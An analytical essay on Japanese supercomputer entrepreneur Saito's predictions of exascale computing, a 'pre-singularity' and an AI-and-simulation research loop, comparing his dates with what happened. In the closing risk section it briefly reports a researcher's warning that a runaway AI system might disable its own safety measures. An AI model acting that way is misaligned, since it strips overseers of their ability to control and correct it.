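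Saito's book エクサスケールの衝撃 (*The Impact of Exascale*) came out around the end of 2014. He predicted a turning point before the singularity, the "pre-singularity" (前特異点), when next-generation supercomputers would transform science and society. It mainly concerns how people live, rather than what machines can do, as in Kurzweil's singularity. According to IoTBiz, a Japanese technology site, Saito expects it around 2030.

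### From faster computers to a life without work

Saito's argument begins with exascale computers, about 100 times as fast as K, Japan's flagship supercomputer at the time. One could do a century's worth of K's calculations in a year. In his slides for a JST symposium on 7 March 2017, Saito stressed that it could also handle problems 100 times as complex, noting that a mouse's brain would be no more intelligent if it ran 100 times as fast.

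His main example was nuclear fusion. Engineers could model an entire reactor on the computer, change the design and run it again, without building a prototype each time. Working reactors would supply plentiful energy, which would make food and goods cheaper. Biologists could move on from genes to proteins and then to the body's whole metabolism. Chip designers would need the new supercomputers to develop the next ones, so progress would be self-reinforcing. Saito expected productivity to grow without limit and medicine to improve so much that people would be free of all the problems of making a living.

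The early steps are plausible, since engineers already used simulation to compare designs. But building even a good reactor design still requires a site, materials and years of construction, and a faster computer shortens only part of that work.

Abundance also doesn't automatically free people from needing a job. The economist Tomohiro Inoue, who wrote a book with Saito in 2017 on whether AI would end capitalism, has long expected general-purpose AI around 2030. In *2050年の未来社会における仕事の在り方*, he warns that it could bring explosive growth together with mass unemployment and a deflationary slump. Workers who lose their wages can't buy the extra goods machines produce, so he thinks a basic income will be necessary.

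### The WIRED summit and Project N.I.

Saito's most prominent appearance was at WIRED Japan's singularity summit in Tokyo on 29 September 2015, which drew more than 600 people. Matsuda spoke first. He said that research investment in the United States, Europe and Japan stood at a ratio of 100 to 10 to 1, and that Japan was certain to lose if this continued. He also said that countries that missed the singularity would fall to the level of developing nations. Dentsu-ho reported that he named PEZY Computing among four Japanese efforts that could reverse Japan's position. Matsuda told the young people in the audience that Saito would build the hardware and that they should write the software.

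In a talk, Saito said that a nation's power would eventually equal the capability of its supercomputers and, later, the performance of its artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle the full range of human intellectual tasks. Japan's government has since taken a broader view of computing power. A Cabinet Office paper on the country's next flagship supercomputer advises against pursuing only rankings on a single measure, such as the TOP500.

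Saito supported his forecast with a calculation. Performance had grown a trillionfold between the first microprocessor in 1971 and 2011, he said, and at this pace would reach 1,126 trillion times the 1971 level by 2021. These numbers are powers of two:

2^40 ≈ 1.1 trillion and 2^50 ≈ 1,126 trillion.

He had evidently assumed that performance doubles every year, or increases 1,024-fold per decade. The actual increase was far smaller. According to Matsuoka's *Overview of Fugaku and its Future Perspectives* (2021), K reached about 11 petaFLOPS on LINPACK and its successor, Fugaku, reached 442. K was the world's fastest computer in 2011 and Fugaku was in mid-2021, so the record rose only about 40-fold in ten years, doubling every 22 or 23 months.

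Saito called the capability of one person "1H" and said that hardware equivalent to a person's neurons and synapses (the connections between neurons) could in theory fit into 800 cubic centimetres. He planned to stack extremely thin chips and link them with UltraMemory's magnetic coupling.

A rough calculation suggests that storing the data for a brain's synapses in 800 cubic centimetres is conceivable. A brain has on the order of 10^14 synapses, so each would get 8 cubic micrometres, or 1.6 square micrometres of silicon on a chip 5 micrometres thick. A memory cell of that period took up less than 0.01 square micrometres, which leaves room for more than 100 bits per synapse. But the stack would also need circuits to compute with the stored values and a way to get rid of the heat.

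Yuji Ichisugi, a researcher at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, told the same summit that human-like AI faced two obstacles: working out the brain's algorithms and reducing the cost of computation. Saito's hardware addressed only the second. By June 2016, researchers had run a model of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement, on 1,024 PEZY-SC chips, according to Saito's *進化し続ける液浸冷却スパコン「Shoubu（菖蒲）」の現在と将来構想* (2016). Nine years later, a joint US-Japanese project was still mapping the mouse brain, according to Matsuoka's *The Convergence of HPC AI and Quantum* (2025).

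At the end of his talk, Saito announced Project N.I. and invited developers to join. The "I" stood for "intelligence" and the "N" for several words, including "new", "Nippon" and "neuro". According to Dentsu-ho, the project was supposed to overtake large Western efforts with Japanese hardware and software. It is unclear what became of it, but it may have continued at Deep Insights, the AI chip company Saito founded nine months after the talk.

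The Cabinet Office's *2030年展望と改革タスクフォース委員名簿* also lists Saito as a member of a government task force on Japan's outlook for 2030, which probably met in autumn 2016. The other members included economists, a mayor and the mathematician Noriko Arai. It is not clear what Saito contributed or whether he influenced the group's conclusions.

### AI hypotheses and simulated experiments

In 2016 Saito began to describe a way for AI and supercomputers to do science together, which he said he had not foreseen when he wrote his book. He explained it in an interview that year and presented it to the JST symposium as "the strongest new foundation for science and technology". It works as a loop:

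1. An AI engine 1,000 times as fast as those of the time extracts patterns from huge amounts of data about nature and society.
2. It compares the patterns and finds regularities among them. Each regularity is a new hypothesis.
3. A supercomputer builds a virtual experiment for each hypothesis and runs it.
4. The system rejects or revises the hypotheses that fail and uses the results in the next round.

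The slides add a "quantum neural network", a device for finding the best of an enormous number of combinations.

Saito wanted to simulate experiments because real ones are slow and expensive. Physicists took a century to confirm gravitational waves directly, and had to build extraordinarily sensitive detectors. An AI would produce far too many hypotheses to test with real experiments, and Saito guessed that only one in 100, or one in 10,000, would hold up.

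Even simulated tests would take time. A test that took a current machine half a year would take about 4.4 hours on a computer 1,000 times as fast. If one hypothesis in 100 passed, the loop would find a successful one every 18 days, but at one in 10,000 it would take five years. The AI would therefore have to select promising hypotheses before testing them on the supercomputer.

The more fundamental difficulty is that a simulation calculates what follows from the laws its programmers put in. If engineers know the equations for the hot gas in a fusion reactor, they can use a simulation to test whether a new magnet design would contain it. They can also reject a hypothesis that contradicts existing measurements. But a simulation can't establish that the equations are true. A program based on Einstein's theory of gravity produces gravitational waves and one based on Newton's doesn't, but only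 a detector could show which theory was right.

This is a serious problem for Saito's most ambitious example, his hope that the loop would eventually verify a unified theory of all the forces in nature. The virtual laboratory would already need to contain the correct laws, which are what physicists want to discover. Saito expected simulated experiments to be more precise than real ones, but more precise calculations would not correct errors in the laws being simulated.

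Later government programmes resemble his loop but still include real experiments. A 2024 report for Japan's science ministry describes "AI for Science" as combining AI and simulation with real-time data and automated experiments. The US Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is meant to connect supercomputers and AI agents with tools for autonomous experiments, according to RIKEN (2026). Saito saw early that AI and supercomputers would work together in research, but he was probably wrong about how much laboratory work they could replace.

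### How his dates moved

Saito moved his forecasts to earlier dates as AI improved. The revised dates come from the 2016 interview, which circulates as an unofficial copy, and it is unclear where the interview first appeared. His 2017 slides confirm the revised date for exascale.

| Milestone | Book, about 2014 | Interview, 2016 | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exascale computer | 2020 | 2018 | 2022 on the TOP500 |
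| Loop of AI and simulation begins | – | 2019 | Partial versions, with real experiments |
| Pre-singularity | About 2030 | Possibly 2025 | Did not happen by 2025 |
| Singularity | – | 2030 | Open |

The exascale date fits his assumption of yearly doubling. Going from K's 11 petaFLOPS in late 2011 to one exaFLOPS takes about six and a half doublings, which gives mid-2018. RIKEN's *To exascale and beyond* (March 2019) still placed the exascale era in the early 2020s. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the first machine on the TOP500 to pass one exaFLOPS, with 1.102 exaFLOPS in May 2022. Two Chinese machines reportedly reached exascale in 2021, but their operators submitted no results.

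Saito comes closer to being right under a looser definition of exascale. Matsuoka, who directs RIKEN's supercomputing centre, calls the LINPACK threshold "symbolic" because it is a poor guide to real applications. By his figures, an application on the American supercomputer Summit ran at about 2 exaFLOPS in 2018, using less precise arithmetic. But Saito most likely meant the stricter standard, since he compared his planned machines with K and its successor, and his chip roadmap extended to an exaFLOPS in double precision.

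He also wanted his own group to build the first exascale machine. In slides from March 2017, he described 100 petaFLOPS as technically possible that year and more than one exaFLOPS as possible during 2018. Gyoukou reached less than 20 petaFLOPS. An exascale version would have needed about 520,000 chips, 52 times as many as Gyoukou. At the same efficiency, it would have drawn about 70 megawatts, more than three times as much as Frontier.

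The group also had trouble making much smaller machines reliable. Saito reported in June 2016 that Shoubu had long been unable to finish large calculations that used the whole system because its power supplies kept shutting down. His team replaced nearly all the hardware in May and only then measured more than one petaFLOPS. Saito's arrest in December 2017 ended any chance of an exascale machine under his leadership, but he would almost certainly have missed the 2018 date anyway.

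The pre-singularity is harder to date because Saito set no measurable threshold. He said only that there was a considerable chance of it by 2025, and that this also depended on politicians and the public understanding it. By any ordinary reading, it had not arrived by then, since most adults still had to work for a living and pay for energy and food.

### How AI progress changes the picture

Saito's predictions about the speed of AI were much more accurate. In 2016 he said that victories over human players at shogi and Go were only the beginning, and that AI would soon produce new scientific ideas. Ten years later, AI was solving well-known open problems in mathematics. *ウェルカム・トゥ・シンギュラリティ by イーロン・マスク* (Imaizumi, 2026) describes a chart of problems solved since 2000 that turns almost vertical in the second half of 2026. Elon Musk shared the chart with the words "Welcome to the Singularity".

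Mathematics is also the field where Saito's loop works best. An AI can propose a proof, and a computer can check every step without an experiment. The check requires correct rules, which mathematicians have, but it doesn't require an exascale simulation.

Saito's prediction about proteins came true in a similar way. By 2022 AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, had predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins. It had learned from structures that biologists had determined in the laboratory over decades. Saito was right that computers would transform the field, but his book had emphasized supercomputers more than the kind of AI that made the decisive advance.

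Saito's date of 2030 for the singularity looks much less eccentric now than it did in 2016. The AI researcher Shota Imai told an audience at Japan's Ministry of Finance in 2025 that advances in AI had almost always come sooner than researchers forecast, except in human-like physical tasks by robots. He cited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who expected superintelligence in 2030 or 2031. The exception matters for Saito because the life without work he envisions depends on machines that can build houses and grow food.

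Some Japanese researchers rejected the idea of a singularity. Arai, Saito's colleague on the government task force, argued in a 2018 book that it would not come because computers can only do mathematics, which can express logic, probability and statistics but not everything that people understand by meaning. Systems built on statistics have since solved problems that expert mathematicians had failed to solve. This is strong evidence against the practical side of her argument, but it does not settle whether such systems understand meaning as people do.

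An essay in the January 2015 issue of *Jōhō Shori*, the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan, questioned whether machines could defeat humanity at all. It argued that a contest needs a common scale, such as winning at shogi, whereas two people who taste the same fish have different sensations, neither of which is better. The essay concerns the singularity in general, and much of Saito's forecast could hold even if the objection is right, because cheap energy and better medicine don't require a machine to outdo people at everything.

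### Risk and control

Neither Dentsu-ho's report of the 2015 talk nor Saito's slides from 2016 and 2017 contain a position on the dangers of AI or how people should control it. He may have discussed the subject elsewhere. Ichisugi warned at the WIRED summit that people could misuse AI for weapons or crime, and that a runaway system might later disable its own safety measures.

In the 2016 interview, Saito said that people would probably not understand many of the hypotheses AI produced. The interviewer laughed and said this might be frightening. Saito replied that he had not expected it when he wrote the book, then said when the loop would start. He did not explain how people could check hypotheses they couldn't follow, or who would decide how to use them.

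Saito stressed the danger that Japan would fall behind other countries, especially China. His 2017 slides show the number of Chinese machines in the TOP500 rising from 37 in June 2015 to 171 in November 2016, while the number of Japanese machines fell from 40 to 27. He predicted that China would have more than 300 by June 2018, but it had 206. He told the summit that national power equals AI performance. If so, a country that slows down to make its systems safer gives up power to its rivals. Saito does not appear to have said how governments should deal with this conflict between safety and power.
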